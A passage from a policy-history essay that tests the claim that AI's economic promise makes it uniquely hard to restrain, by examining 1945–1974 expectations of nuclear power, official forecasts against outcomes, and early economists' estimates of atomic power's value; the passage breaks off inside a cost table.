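# Early Atomic Age expectations of a nuclear-powered economy and their bearing on AI restraint

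## The claim about AI and what it assumes about nuclear energy

From 1945 until the early 1970s, many officials, scientists and journalists expected atomic energy to remake the economy. Atomic energy was then the name for the energy that heavy atoms release when they split, whether in a power station or a bomb. People looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter", and some engineers wanted to dig canals with nuclear explosives. During the same years governments negotiated over limits on the technology, and several of the talks ended in treaties.

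This history bears on some writers' claim that artificial intelligence (AI) promises so much money that governments will find it harder to restrain than any earlier dangerous technology. Defenders of this uniqueness claim usually contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which governments have at least partly limited.

### Who makes the claim

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI is "such a glittering prize" that human civilization will find it very difficult "to impose any restraints on it at all". Axios, in *Behind the Curtain*, picked this out as the bleakest passage of the essay. As evidence, Amodei said that Anthropic had lobbied for export controls on chips and for what he considered modest regulation, and that US policymakers had largely rejected both because trillions of dollars a year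 were at stake. He also called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he has since put forward proposals for slowing it.

Amodei ranks nuclear weapons among the crises that a civilization must survive before it reaches AI, "the hardest and final challenge", but he does not compare the economics of AI with the economics of nuclear energy. Dasdan makes that comparison explicitly in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper from December 2025. He compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI the hardest to control on every one. Two of the eight concern money. Under strategic value, he writes, "Economic incentives for nuclear development are weak." Under convergence, his term for whether economic and military motives push in the same direction, he rates nuclear technology "military only" and AI "military + economic".

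The reasoning behind that rating is the best worked-out version of the uniqueness claim. If the great powers settled their military rivalry over AI, firms would still race each other for profit, and the technology would advance anyway. If the firms agreed to slow down instead, armed forces would still want better systems. On Dasdan's account, the only motive for nuclear weapons was military, so a military bargain could be enough.

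*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a June 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a similar, shorter argument. It calls AI a truly general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy, and notes by contrast that "Less than 10% of the world's energy comes from nuclear power". It also raises other objections to the nuclear comparison, chiefly that AI has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium that a group of states could withhold. Those objections don't depend on economic promise, so the atomic enthusiasm of the 1950s doesn't answer them.

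### Expected gain and realised gain

Dasdan and the AI Frontiers commentators judge nuclear energy by how it turned out, but AI by forecasts. The nuclear figure, a share of world energy in 2025, is a measured outcome. Dasdan's one concession, that there was "some civilian nuclear power development which proved separable" from the military side, also relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1950 knew what would prove separable. Amodei's figures of roughly $3 trillion in annual revenue and economic growth of 10–20% a year are forecasts. They belong to scenarios he thinks plausible if AI becomes as capable as he expects, and he may well be right.

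The difference matters because a government that is deciding whether to accept a limit has only its expectations to go on. A simple way to write this down is to let $S$ be the security the government expects from the limit, $M$ the military advantage it expects to give up, and $G$ the economic gain it expects to give up. Roughly, it agrees when

$$S > M + G$$

This condition does not include the gain the technology actually brings decades later. The uniqueness claim amounts to saying that $G$ is enormous for AI and was small for nuclear energy. Nuclear power's modest share of world energy today would be evidence that $G$ was small only if the people who negotiated the limits had forecast that share correctly.

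Government decisions are more complicated than an inequality suggests. In Amodei's own account, which concerns domestic politics, AI companies and their investors have money at stake, and the government has tied its fortunes to theirs. But this mechanism also depends on expectations, since investors fund data centres today for the revenue they expect later.

Some direct evidence shows that people in 1946 did not regard the incentives as weak. That March, five consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). They listed what atomic energy could contribute to a nation's military power, its "possible economic welfare" and its security, and concluded that "the incentive to other nations to press their own developments is overwhelming". They also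 judged the forces behind national rivalry over its raw materials far more powerful than those behind rivalry over oil. People now write very similar things about AI. The report is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the consultants combined military and economic motives and used the word "possible" only for the economic one.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) supply evidence for both sides in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the attempts at nuclear control between 1944 and 1951. They find that planners ruled out a ban on nuclear technology because it would have sacrificed the potential benefits, so expected gains did shape policy. But they also describe the technology's economic value at the time as "unclear", and they think AI has greater economic potential. An unclear gain is not necessarily a weak one, but it is also not the trillions that Amodei has in mind.

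Citing nuclear power's small share of world energy today as proof that there was little to restrain may also be circular. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* includes nuclear power among the valuable technologies that existing institutions have held back. If that is even partly correct, the share is small partly because of restraint.

The most careful scholarly version of the claim avoids much of this criticism. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rated 24 weapon technologies on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and on how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use them, which they call integration. They rate nuclear technology as low in integration for the whole period from 1945 to 2020, whereas they split the histories of rockets and space technology into periods because the ratings changed. They expect the military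 and civilian uses of AI to be hard to tell apart and AI to be widely integrated, and think that efforts to control it will therefore face "insurmountable challenges". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the same two properties to conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

Vaynman and Volpe can reasonably give nuclear energy a single "niche" rating for 75 years, even though many people in 1955 thought it was about to stop being a niche, because their argument is about spying. Inspectors who visit a plant may learn secrets unrelated to the treaty, and they will learn more if the technology is used throughout the economy. Actual use is the right measure of this risk because inspectors can only learn secrets from industries that already exist. Evidence about what people once hoped for from atomic energy therefore mostly doesn't weaken this argument, but it could seriously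 weaken Dasdan's two economic ratings.

### How reactors and bombs are related

A neutron that strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom can split it, a process called fission. Fission releases a great deal of energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei and sustain a chain reaction. *Nuclear 101*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains that a reactor releases the energy slowly to generate electricity, while a bomb releases it all at once.

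Few materials can sustain such a reaction. The relevant ones, called fissile materials, are plutonium and uranium with enough uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors need about 3–5%, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Nuclear weapons*, and reaching that level takes an enrichment plant. Weapon-grade uranium usually contains more than 90% uranium-235, and NTI estimates that a first-generation bomb would need about 25 kilograms of it. Reactors create plutonium by irradiating uranium, and a reprocessing plant then recovers it from the spent fuel, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*.

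Civilian and military nuclear programmes share most of their steps. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, and an ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor produces plutonium as it runs. Barnard and colleagues called the peaceful and military development of atomic energy "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1957 CIA report concluding that a country with fairly large civilian reactors and processing facilities would need relatively little further investment to start a weapons programme.

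Dasdan nevertheless rates nuclear technology as separable, since power stations use low-enriched uranium and weapons do not. He is right about the fuel, but Vaynman and Volpe look at the plants that produce it and rate the technology as hard to distinguish. The plants probably matter more for a treaty, because an inspector who confirms that a plant is making reactor fuel today still has to worry that it could make weapons material next year.

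One proposed use of nuclear energy, the peaceful nuclear explosion, was closer to the bomb than any reactor was. It meant setting off a nuclear device for engineering or industry, such as to dig a canal or free natural gas from rock. The device works the same way as a bomb, so a government that banned all nuclear explosions would also have to give up these uses.

### Two kinds of restraint

In the inequality above, $G$ is the economic gain that a government would give up under a particular limit, which can be far smaller than the total gain it hopes for from the technology. A government could believe that atomic power would transform its economy and still expect to give up little economic gain under a ban on bombs, as long as the ban did not restrict power stations.

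A restraint on nuclear weapons limits their making, testing or spread and leaves economic uses of nuclear technology open. One example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the treaty bans only weapons. States could still produce fissile material if they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that the purpose was peaceful. The agency does this through safeguards, which are accounting and inspection measures intended to reveal any diversion of nuclear material from civilian use to weapons.

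A restraint on the economic use itself forbids, delays or raises the cost of something people expect to be profitable. Barnard and colleagues proposed one in 1946. They had concluded that inspection could not provide security while nations ran their own enrichment plants and made their own plutonium, so they wanted an international agency to take over the dangerous activities, including fissile material production. National and private bodies would have kept as much freedom as possible in everything else, but no country could have owned all of its atomic power industry. The negotiations that followed had failed by the end of the year, so the proposal is an example of such a restraint, but not evidence that governments will accept one.

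The two kinds sometimes overlap. Safeguards help enforce a limit on weapons, but they require foreign inspections of civilian plants, and a company worried about its trade secrets may consider that a burden.

### The argument against the uniqueness claim

With those distinctions in place, the case against the claim has five premises.

1. Influential people expected nuclear energy to become economically central. The sections on what officials and the public expected, and on what economists calculated, test this.
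2. Governments agreed to limits while that expectation was alive. The five episodes test it, from the 1946 plan for international control to the 1996 treaty text that prohibited peaceful nuclear explosions.
3. The people who agreed to the limits shared the expectation. The same five episodes bear on this.
4. The limits touched the expected gain. This too depends on the episodes, above all on the ones about peaceful nuclear explosions and the fear of losing nuclear markets.
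5. AI is similar enough to nuclear energy for the result to carry over. The section on how the comparison with AI holds up examines this.

If all five hold, a large expected economic gain does not by itself make a technology impossible to restrain, so AI's economic promise alone does not show that AI can't be restrained. AI could still be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons were, because its promise is larger or because software is harder to inspect.

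Public speeches are weak evidence that governments expected atomic energy to be economically central. A minister who talked about an atomic age may have had an adviser who calculated that nuclear power would save only a little compared with coal. The premise about shared belief guards against a related error, which is to treat one agency's enthusiasm as evidence of what others believed. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both made nuclear weapons and promoted civilian nuclear power from 1947 to 1975, so it had reasons to play up the benefits. Its enthusiasm does not establish that US diplomats believed its claims.

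The fourth premise is probably the most important. If every successful limit restrained only the weapon, a defender of the uniqueness claim can reasonably reply that governments kept the part of nuclear technology they expected to be profitable and gave up the part they didn't, and that AI can't be divided this way because the same model writes software for a bank and for an army. Answering this reply requires at least one case in which governments knowingly gave up, delayed or taxed something they expected to be worth money.

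The economic promise of nuclear energy may have helped restraint. The AI Frontiers commentators describe the non-proliferation system as "essentially an export cartel", which gives some countries access to nuclear materials for energy and denies it to others that want weapons. Such a cartel has leverage only over countries that want the goods. If governments accepted limits partly to get reactors, then high hopes for atomic power made agreement easier, and the assumption that economic promise always works against restraint is wrong.

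The general-purpose objection to comparing the two technologies is a standard one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and argues that the comparison can be useful without a close match, for instance by showing which policies would not transfer. The five-premise argument requires a closer match, because the relationship between expected profit and willingness to accept limits has to work similarly in both cases. At least one difference makes this difficult. When Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021, AI was already a major economic technology in the hands of private companies, whereas states controlled and funded nuclear technology in its first decades. A government that restrains an existing industry has to face its shareholders, employees and customers, whereas giving up a hoped-for industry disappoints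 people.

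## What officials and the public expected from atomic energy, 1945 to 1974

Whether influential people expected nuclear energy to become central to the economy varied widely by group and year. Magazine writers expected it from the autumn of 1945. The Atomic Energy Commission made its largest forecasts in the late 1960s and early 1970s. American presidents praised peaceful uses of atomic energy throughout the period, but until Richard Nixon they seem to have treated it more as a diplomatic asset than as the basis of the future economy.

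### Atomic cars and the first expert estimates

After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, journalists, politicians and business leaders soon began describing a civilian atomic age. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) quotes Newsweek's list of ideas, which included atomic aircraft and cars, a small power plant for each home, and tiny generators wired into clothing to cool people in summer and warm them in winter. Newsweek admitted that some of this was fantastic, but reported that conservative scientists and industrialists were describing a future that would "make the comic-strip prophecies of Buck Rogers look obsolete".

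Experts asked for a date were more restrained. At a National Association of Manufacturers congress soon after the war, James Conant, the president of Harvard, asked eight of them how long it would take to develop a 100,000-kilowatt atomic plant that could compete with coal at $15 a ton. TIME reported the answers. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, expected it to take decades. The Princeton physicist John Wheeler said three to ten years. Two industrial executives said ten years if scientists set to work at once, and a third, George Felbeck of Carbide and Carbon Chemicals, said 15 to 25. William Laurence, the science reporter of The New York Times, said only that it depended.

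The question was also easier than it sounds. McKinney (1956), in *Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy As an Instrument in International Relations*, put the price of coal for power stations in US industrial centres at $8 a ton, and the price of the same coal delivered abroad at $22 or more. A plant that could only match $15 coal might have suited Italy, but it would have lost money in most of the United States. So even the optimists at the congress weren't necessarily forecasting cheap electricity for Americans. Felbeck's guess held up best, since in 1962 the AEC was still predicting that nuclear power would be competitive in 1968, and only in regions where fuel was expensive.

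The eight experts generally agreed that cars and aircraft could not use atomic power any time soon, because the metal shielding against radiation would be too heavy. Experts had therefore dismissed the best-known popular vision almost as soon as it appeared. The eight thought large ships, and possibly locomotives, might be able to carry the shielding.

For several years after that, the US government did little to bring civilian power closer. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a near-monopoly on the technology and barred private companies from using it commercially. US Department of Energy historians Holl, Anders and Buck (1986) write in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* that the country devoted nearly all its atomic resources to weapons between 1946 and 1952, and that scarce uranium ruled out civilian reactors. An experimental reactor in Idaho generated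 a little electricity in December 1951. Two years later, none of the AEC's reactor projects promised significant civilian power within the decade.

Congress opened nuclear technology to private companies in a new Atomic Energy Act in August 1954. By then both parties regarded civilian nuclear power as a vital goal, only partly for economic reasons. According to Walker and Wellock, forecasters in the early 1950s thought the country would eventually need atomic power but saw no immediate need for it. Officials mostly feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1953 that "power hungry countries will gravitate toward the U.S.S.R." if it won the race.

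A government's reason for wanting reactors matters for the inequality in the previous section, where $G$ is the economic gain it expects to give up. A government that wants reactors for prestige may resist limits on them as hard as one that wants cheap electricity, but its resistance is not evidence that $G$ is large. American enthusiasm in 1954 came from both motives, and the historians who have studied it most closely think prestige mattered more.

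### Strauss and "too cheap to meter"

On 6 September 1954 President Eisenhower started work on the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. He passed a neutron wand over a counter, which sent a signal to a bulldozer 1,200 miles away. The government would own the reactor, and Holl and colleagues note that the plant had no chance of producing electricity at an economic cost.

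Ten days later Lewis Strauss, whom Eisenhower had appointed chairman of the AEC the year before, told the National Association of Science Writers in New York that it was "not too much to expect" that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home. He also predicted that they would know of great famines only from history, travel over and under the seas with little danger, and live far longer than their parents. *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*, from Today in Science History, cites the New York Times report of the next day, headlined "Abundant Power From Atom Seen".

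Strauss did not name the source of this electricity. Critics of nuclear power later quoted the phrase as a broken promise by the industry, which replied that he had meant fusion. Fusion joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, and no commercial power station uses it. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, published the most thorough version of this defence, citing Strauss's son, former AEC staff and a biographer. When Strauss spoke, the AEC was running a secret fusion programme, Project Sherwood, which he championed, so the Forum argued that he had probably left out the power source on purpose. It added that Strauss knew nuclear power would not pay for some years.

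Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), checked Strauss's papers at the Herbert Hoover Presidential Library and reports in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that he found no evidence that fusion was the hidden subject of the speech. Strauss's staff had suggested topics from the civilian fission programme, such as the new Atomic Energy Act and the Shippingport plant, and the speech discussed the discovery of fission and whether fission power could be economical. In a surviving memo, *National Association of Science Writers Address*, Allardice (1954) urged Strauss to talk about radioactive fallout and did not mention fusion power, which is weak further evidence.

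Archives can't settle the question alone, because Strauss might well have kept a secret programme out of his speech notes. His later public statements are better evidence. A few days after the speech, on the radio programme Meet the Press, reporters asked him about the phrase and about "commercial power from atomic piles" ("pile" was an early word for a reactor). He answered that he expected his children and grandchildren to have power too cheap to be metered, "just as we have water today", and that the day might be close at hand. When he finally disclosed the fusion programme, in August 1955, he called it a "very long range" prospect and said there had been no breakthroughs. He almost certainly meant fission, since it would be odd to promise fusion power within a generation while the programme was secret and then play it down once he could discuss it.

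The comparison with water also makes the prediction somewhat less far-fetched than it sounds. Households with unmetered water still pay for it, usually through a flat charge, because reading meters isn't worth the trouble. Strauss made the extreme claim that electricity would be too cheap to be worth metering, but he did not claim it would be free.

Strauss said his forecasts were not the view of the US government. Before making them, he told the science writers that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions", but that "as a person" he felt no such inhibition. Walker and Wellock call the forecast a flight of fancy that did not represent the AEC or the young nuclear industry, and utility executives disowned it at the time. James Ramey, a later AEC commissioner, recalled that nobody had taken it very seriously.

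William Laurence, who was in the room, had earlier given Conant a qualified answer, but he now wrote that "all signs point to" nuclear fuel so cheap within ten years that only hydroelectric power could compete. He repeated Strauss's phrase in articles and in a book. The speech is therefore good evidence of what Strauss believed and what newspaper readers heard, but poor evidence of what the AEC's staff had calculated.

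### Geneva and the McKinney panel

Public excitement probably peaked in the summer of 1955. That August, the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United States had promoted the conference and released some of its reactor secrets there. It also brought a working research reactor, which it later sold to Switzerland. The conference's president, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. Forecasters in the mid-1950s commonly assumed that larger plants and accumulated experience would halve the cost of generating power from fission, compared with already optimistic estimates for the plants then under construction.

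While the delegates were meeting, the magazine *Look* ran Woodbury (1955), *The Utopian Promise of the Peacetime Atom*, which promised atomic ships in 10 to 20 years, atomic aircraft in perhaps 25 and central atomic heating for homes. Woodbury also imagined using hydrogen explosives to dig a second Panama Canal. But he had adopted some of the experts' caution. He doubted that cars would ever run on atomic power, and he wrote that atomic electricity couldn't yet compete with coal and oil. He expected its first customers to be places with little other power, such as parts of India or a military base in the Arctic. The popular vision of 1955 was still utopian, but it was far more about power stations, medicine and farming than the gadgets of 1945.

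Articles like this one show what editors thought readers wanted, which isn't quite the same as what the public believed. Robert McKinney, a New Mexico newspaper publisher, claimed in 1956 that the peaceful atom had "completely captured the imaginations of the peoples of the world", but he was arguing for an aid programme, which gave him a reason to say so.

McKinney had just chaired the first full official survey of the subject. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, had appointed his panel of nine private citizens in March 1955 and received their report in January 1956. The panel consulted 327 experts and commissioned 50 special studies. According to TIME's *The Nuclear Revolution*, the panel rejected the atomic car because it would have weighed 100,000 pounds and the atomic airliner because its shielding would have been too heavy. It thought an atomic locomotive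 would be no better than a diesel.

The panel was very optimistic about industry and electricity. It found that US companies were saving about $100 million a year by spending about $1 million on radioactive isotopes, for uses such as finding flaws in welds. It thought atomic power could compete with conventional plants by 1965. By 1980, atomic plants might have a capacity of 135 million kilowatts, a fifth of the national total, and atomic energy might provide a tenth of the heat that industry used to refine ore and make glass. The panel expected $27 billion in sales of atomic power equipment between 1960 and 1980, and thought the foreign market for reactors might be worth $30 billion.

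The panel's chairman, McKinney, was somewhat more careful on timing, saying in speeches that May that atomic power would not be broadly competitive in the United States until the third generation of plants or later. But he thought that within 25 years the country might get more electricity from the atom than it then got from all other sources combined, and he called such predictions "conservative forecasts by hardheaded men". In 1981, US nuclear plants produced less than half that amount. He also expected atomic engines to drive a large part of the US tanker and ore-carrier fleets within one or two decades, but that didn't happen at all.

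McKinney mainly argued that other countries needed atomic power more than the United States did. His panel estimated that American coal would last about 500 years at current rates of use, while Europe was buying American coal at $22 a ton. The panel wanted the United States to help build a million kilowatts of atomic capacity abroad, if possible by 1960.

The same report included an estimate of Middle Eastern oil reserves that undermined this argument. An expert group using oil companies' confidential data had raised the figure for proved reserves from 97 billion barrels to 230 billion. By 1960, about five years after Geneva, cheap Middle Eastern oil and rising European coal output had badly damaged the case for nuclear power in Europe, and the first wave of confidence was over. Euratom, which six European countries had formed to develop nuclear power, lowered its forecasts of capacity for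 the 1970s.

### The official forecasts and what happened

The AEC's plans at the start of the 1960s were more modest. In February 1960 it published a ten-year programme to make nuclear power competitive in the parts of the country where fuel was expensive. In March 1962 President Kennedy asked the AEC for "a new and hard look at the role of nuclear power in our economy" by 1 September (Kennedy (1962), *Letter to the Chairman, Atomic Energy Commission*). Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who chaired the AEC, delivered the AEC's reply in November.

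In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962), Seaborg told Kennedy that nuclear power could become competitive by 1968 in areas where electricity was expensive. He also argued that the Commission had focused too much on the short term. Ordinary reactors use less than 1% of mined uranium, so he wanted to develop breeder reactors, which turn the rest into new fuel. The Commission forecast 5,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1970 and 40,000 by 1980. A large reactor of the 1970s had a capacity of about 1,000 megawatts. The Commission also said nuclear plants could supply up to two-thirds of the country's electricity by 2000, but warned that this estimate was optimistic.

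In December 1963 a New Jersey utility bought a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek from General Electric, expecting it to cost less to run than a conventional plant within five years of opening. Within four years of that purchase, utilities had ordered 75 nuclear plants with a combined capacity of more than 45,000 megawatts, according to Holl and colleagues. That was already more than the AEC had forecast in 1962 for 1980. In 1967 the AEC raised its forecast for 1980 to between 120,000 and 170,000 megawatts.

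The forecasts grew again in the early 1970s. The AEC predicted in 1973 that the United States would need 1,000 reactors by 2000, according to the encyclopedia entry *U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*. The International Atomic Energy Agency forecast between 3.6 and 5 million megawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide for the same year.

| Date | Forecaster | Target year | Forecast | Outcome (approximate) |
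|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | McKinney panel | 1980 | 135,000 MW, 20% of US capacity | 52,000 MW, 9% |
| 1962 | AEC | 1970 | 5,000 MW in the US | 7,000 MW |
| 1962 | AEC | 1980 | 40,000 MW in the US | 52,000 MW |
| 1962 | AEC | 2000 | Up to two-thirds of US electricity | One-fifth |
| 1967 | AEC | 1980 | 120,000–170,000 MW in the US | 52,000 MW |
| 1973 | AEC | 2000 | 1,000 US reactors | 104 |
| 1973–74 | IAEA | 2000 | 3.6–5 million MW worldwide | 350,000 MW |

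The AEC's 1962 report forecast less nuclear capacity for 1980 than the country had by then, but its forecast for 2000 was more than three times too high. The low forecast for 1980 is easy to miss because people usually describe nuclear forecasting as constantly exaggerated.

The later forecasts were wrong mainly because forecasters assumed the boom would continue. The AEC had few finished plants to learn from. By 1967 utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, while the largest plant Holl and colleagues list as operating had a capacity of only 255 megawatts. Nobody had built or run a reactor of the size the forecasts assumed, and the first cost overruns on the big plants appeared only after the utilities had committed to them.

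Private companies were spending their own money on the same expectation, so these numbers were not just AEC publicity. Several companies paid for plants without any government subsidy. By 1967, unlike in 1954, the people who bought power stations widely believed that nuclear energy would become a central part of the economy.

### Presidents and their budgets

The beliefs of heads of government are probably more relevant to a comparison with AI than the AEC's forecasts, because presidents and prime ministers decide whether to sign treaties. Their private beliefs are hard to recover, but their speeches and budgets often suggest different expectations.

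Eisenhower told the United Nations in December 1953 that atomic energy could become "a great boon, for the benefit of all mankind". In March of that year, his National Security Council had made economically competitive nuclear power a goal of national importance, but his administration would not spend heavily on it. The Shippingport reactor began as a design for an aircraft carrier that the administration had cancelled as too expensive, and the AEC saved the project by removing its naval features. When the McKinney panel reported, Eisenhower thanked its members and promised "careful attention" to their findings (Eisenhower (1956), in *Letter to Clinton P. Anderson, Chairman, Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*), but he did not endorse any of the forecasts.

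Eisenhower was more willing to release nuclear fuel. In February 1956 he approved the release of 40,000 kilograms of nuclear material for power and research reactors at home and abroad, which the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) called the most important step towards peaceful uses in that half-year. The release is a sign of real commitment, but a limited one, because by then the United States had enough uranium to promote peaceful uses abroad without depleting its weapons stockpile.

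Democrats in Congress wanted far more. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield proposed that the AEC build six large nuclear plants in different regions. Gore said that losing the race for nuclear power to the Soviet Union would be "catastrophic". The bill passed the Senate easily but lost in the House by twelve votes. Strauss led the opposition. That June he told an audience in Pittsburgh that "we are not engaged in a kilowatt race", as the New Zealand Press Association's *Development of Atom Power* reported.

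Strauss may still have believed in cheap power. He suspected the Democrats of wanting an atomic version of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal electricity producer, and he thought private companies would reach competitive power sooner. A small federal budget in these years could therefore mean that the president expected little from nuclear power, or that he expected private industry to pay for it.

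Kennedy paid for a crash programme in space but let federal spending on demonstration reactors keep falling. Even his request for a new and hard look at nuclear power came from a letter that Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had drafted with the budget office's help. Kennedy did not endorse the resulting 1962 report. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, objected that the AEC had not considered nuclear energy alongside the country's other energy sources, and his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had been sceptical of the study from the start. Holl and colleagues conclude that the president and his advisers saw no urgent need for civilian nuclear power. Lyndon Johnson signed the 1964 law that let companies own reactor fuel, but the Vietnam War left his administration little money or time for reactors.

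Nixon was the first president to present nuclear power as a main answer to the country's energy needs. In a message to Congress in June 1971, he described the breeder reactor as the nation's best hope for economical clean energy. Utilities had by then been ordering plants for more than seven years, so he was partly responding to existing demand.

### When confidence peaked and when it broke

Expectations for atomic energy peaked twice. The first peak came in 1955 and 1956, with the Geneva conference and the McKinney report, and mostly reflected public excitement and Cold War rivalry. It had faded by 1960, when oil was cheap and Euratom was cutting its forecasts. The second boom began with Oyster Creek in December 1963 and had more money behind it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature during this boom, in 1968. The largest official forecasts date from 1973 and 1974, so those years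 best mark the peak of official expectations.

Problems appeared while the forecasts were still rising. By the end of the 1960s it was clear that earlier estimates of construction costs had been too low. In July 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC had to weigh all of a plant's environmental effects, not just radiation. The ruling slowed licensing and made it more expensive. That year the AEC also learned that the emergency systems meant to flood an overheating reactor core with water might not work as designed. Its hearings on the problem lasted a year and a half and made reactor safety a national issue. The AEC also had to abandon a plan to bury its most dangerous waste in a Kansas salt mine.

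None of this stopped the orders at once. The Arab oil embargo of October 1973 made nuclear power look more competitive, and forecasters and utilities were briefly more confident than ever. But the embargo also pushed up inflation and interest rates, which hurt nuclear plants badly because most of their cost is construction, and it slowed the growth in electricity demand that had justified so many orders. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered in the second half of the 1970s. In a debate on the Boston television station WGBH during Jimmy Carter's presidency, the moderator said that nuclear power supplied about 13% of US electricity and that Carter wanted to rely on it only as a last resort.

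The French government remained confident in nuclear power as the American boom was ending. In March 1974, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a programme of 13 large reactors, and nuclear plants later supplied about three-quarters of France's electricity.

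## What economists calculated atomic power would be worth

The value of atomic power was the amount it would save over the alternative, because a country without reactors would still have had electricity, mostly from coal. The official forecasts counted reactors and megawatts, not this saving. Economists began estimating the saving in 1947, and their cost figures implied that it was small for the United States.

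### The studies of 1947 to 1950

Sam Schurr's article *Economic Aspects of Atomic Energy as a Source of Power* (1947), in the American Economic Review, compared the cost of atomic energy with that of other energy sources, then considered the possible effects of adopting it. Schurr dealt only with electricity because he thought power stations would probably be the first important use, and the existing cost estimates covered only electricity. Factories could in principle also use a reactor's heat directly.

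The estimates were poor. Several early studies relied on a hurried 1946 government report that was too optimistic about costs. Isard (1948), in *Some Economic Implications of Atomic Energy*, discussed the inadequacy of the data, then worked from two estimates of the cost of atomic power. He considered the effects on real output and on households, and spent much of the article on where industry would locate. Atomic power might cost about the same everywhere because uranium weighs almost nothing for the energy it contains, whereas coal is heavy and expensive to move, which makes power costs differ from place to place.

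The most thorough work came from the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute at the University of Chicago. *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* (Marschak and Schurr, 1950) brought together its studies of aluminium, steel, cement, glass, fertilizer, railways, home heating and several other industries. According to *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), an account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researchers asked whether atomic energy could lower each industry's energy costs, whether it would encourage a new way of making the product, and whether factories would move once power cost the same in different places. A summary for business readers, also called *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), reported that uranium added much less to the cost of atomic power than capital charges, the yearly cost of paying for the plant.

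Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote the book's chapter on national and regional economies and its final chapter, on whether atomic power could industrialise "backward areas". Young (2000), in *Atomic Energy and the Application of Early Models of Technological Change*, places the atomic studies of 1946 to 1954 among the early attempts to model how a new technology affects an economy. His earlier *Atomic Energy Costing* (Young, 1998) surveys Marschak and Simon's letters about the project and includes an appendix on the "economic" and "trigger" effects of technological change. Economic effects include lower electricity bills, while trigger effects are presumably the further growth that cheaper power sets off, such as a smelter that nobody would otherwise have built.

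According to Young, Isard criticised the Cowles method at the time. His own article discussed cultural and institutional conditions, technical inflexibilities in production and "dynamic forces", all of which are hard to put into a table of costs.

### What free fuel would have saved

The core calculation is short. Suppose a country spends a share $s$ of its national income on some input, and a new technology lowers the cost of that input by a proportion $c$. The country can buy the same quantity as before and spend the difference on something else, so its income rises by roughly

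$$g = s \times c$$

A country that spends 4% of its income on electricity gains about 1% of its income if the cost falls by a quarter. However cheap electricity becomes, the gain on the quantity the country already uses can't exceed the 4% it was spending.

American figures for 1952 give a small $s$. The economist Richard Tybout, in *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning*, a 1957 paper for a congressional study, cited an average income of $1,857 a head, or about $290 billion for 157 million people. He put hydroelectric output at 112 billion kilowatt-hours. According to Bradley's *Nuclear Power* (2026), 80% of US electricity in the 1950s came from fossil fuels and 20% from hydro, so total output was roughly 500 billion kilowatt-hours.

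In *Federal Expenditure Policy for Economic Growth and Stability*, another paper for the 1957 study, Mayer used a generating cost of 7 mills (0.7 cents) per kilowatt-hour for conventional power. At that cost, the country spent about $3.5 billion on generating electricity, and $s$ was about 1.2%.

The next step is to find how much of the 7 mills was fuel. Coal for power stations cost about $8 a ton in US industrial centres, by McKinney's figures. Tybout gave the heat in a ton of coal as 7,680 kilowatt-hours, and a power station turned about 30% of it into electricity, so a ton yielded about 2,300 kilowatt-hours and the fuel cost about 3.5 mills for each. That is half the cost of generation. Hydroelectric plants burned no fuel, so free fuel would have lowered the total cost of generation by 40%, and

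$$g = 1.2\% \times 40\% \approx 0.5\%$$

This is about $1.4 billion a year. Tybout put the recent growth of the US economy at about 2.5% a year, so ordinary growth added that much to annual output in roughly ten weeks.

Even this figure is generous, since it assumes that utilities could have put free atomic fuel into their existing coal plants. They would actually have needed reactors, which cost more. Mayer set out illustrative costs for a large nuclear plant built in the 1960s:

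| Cost component | Mills per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Building the plant | 6.0 |
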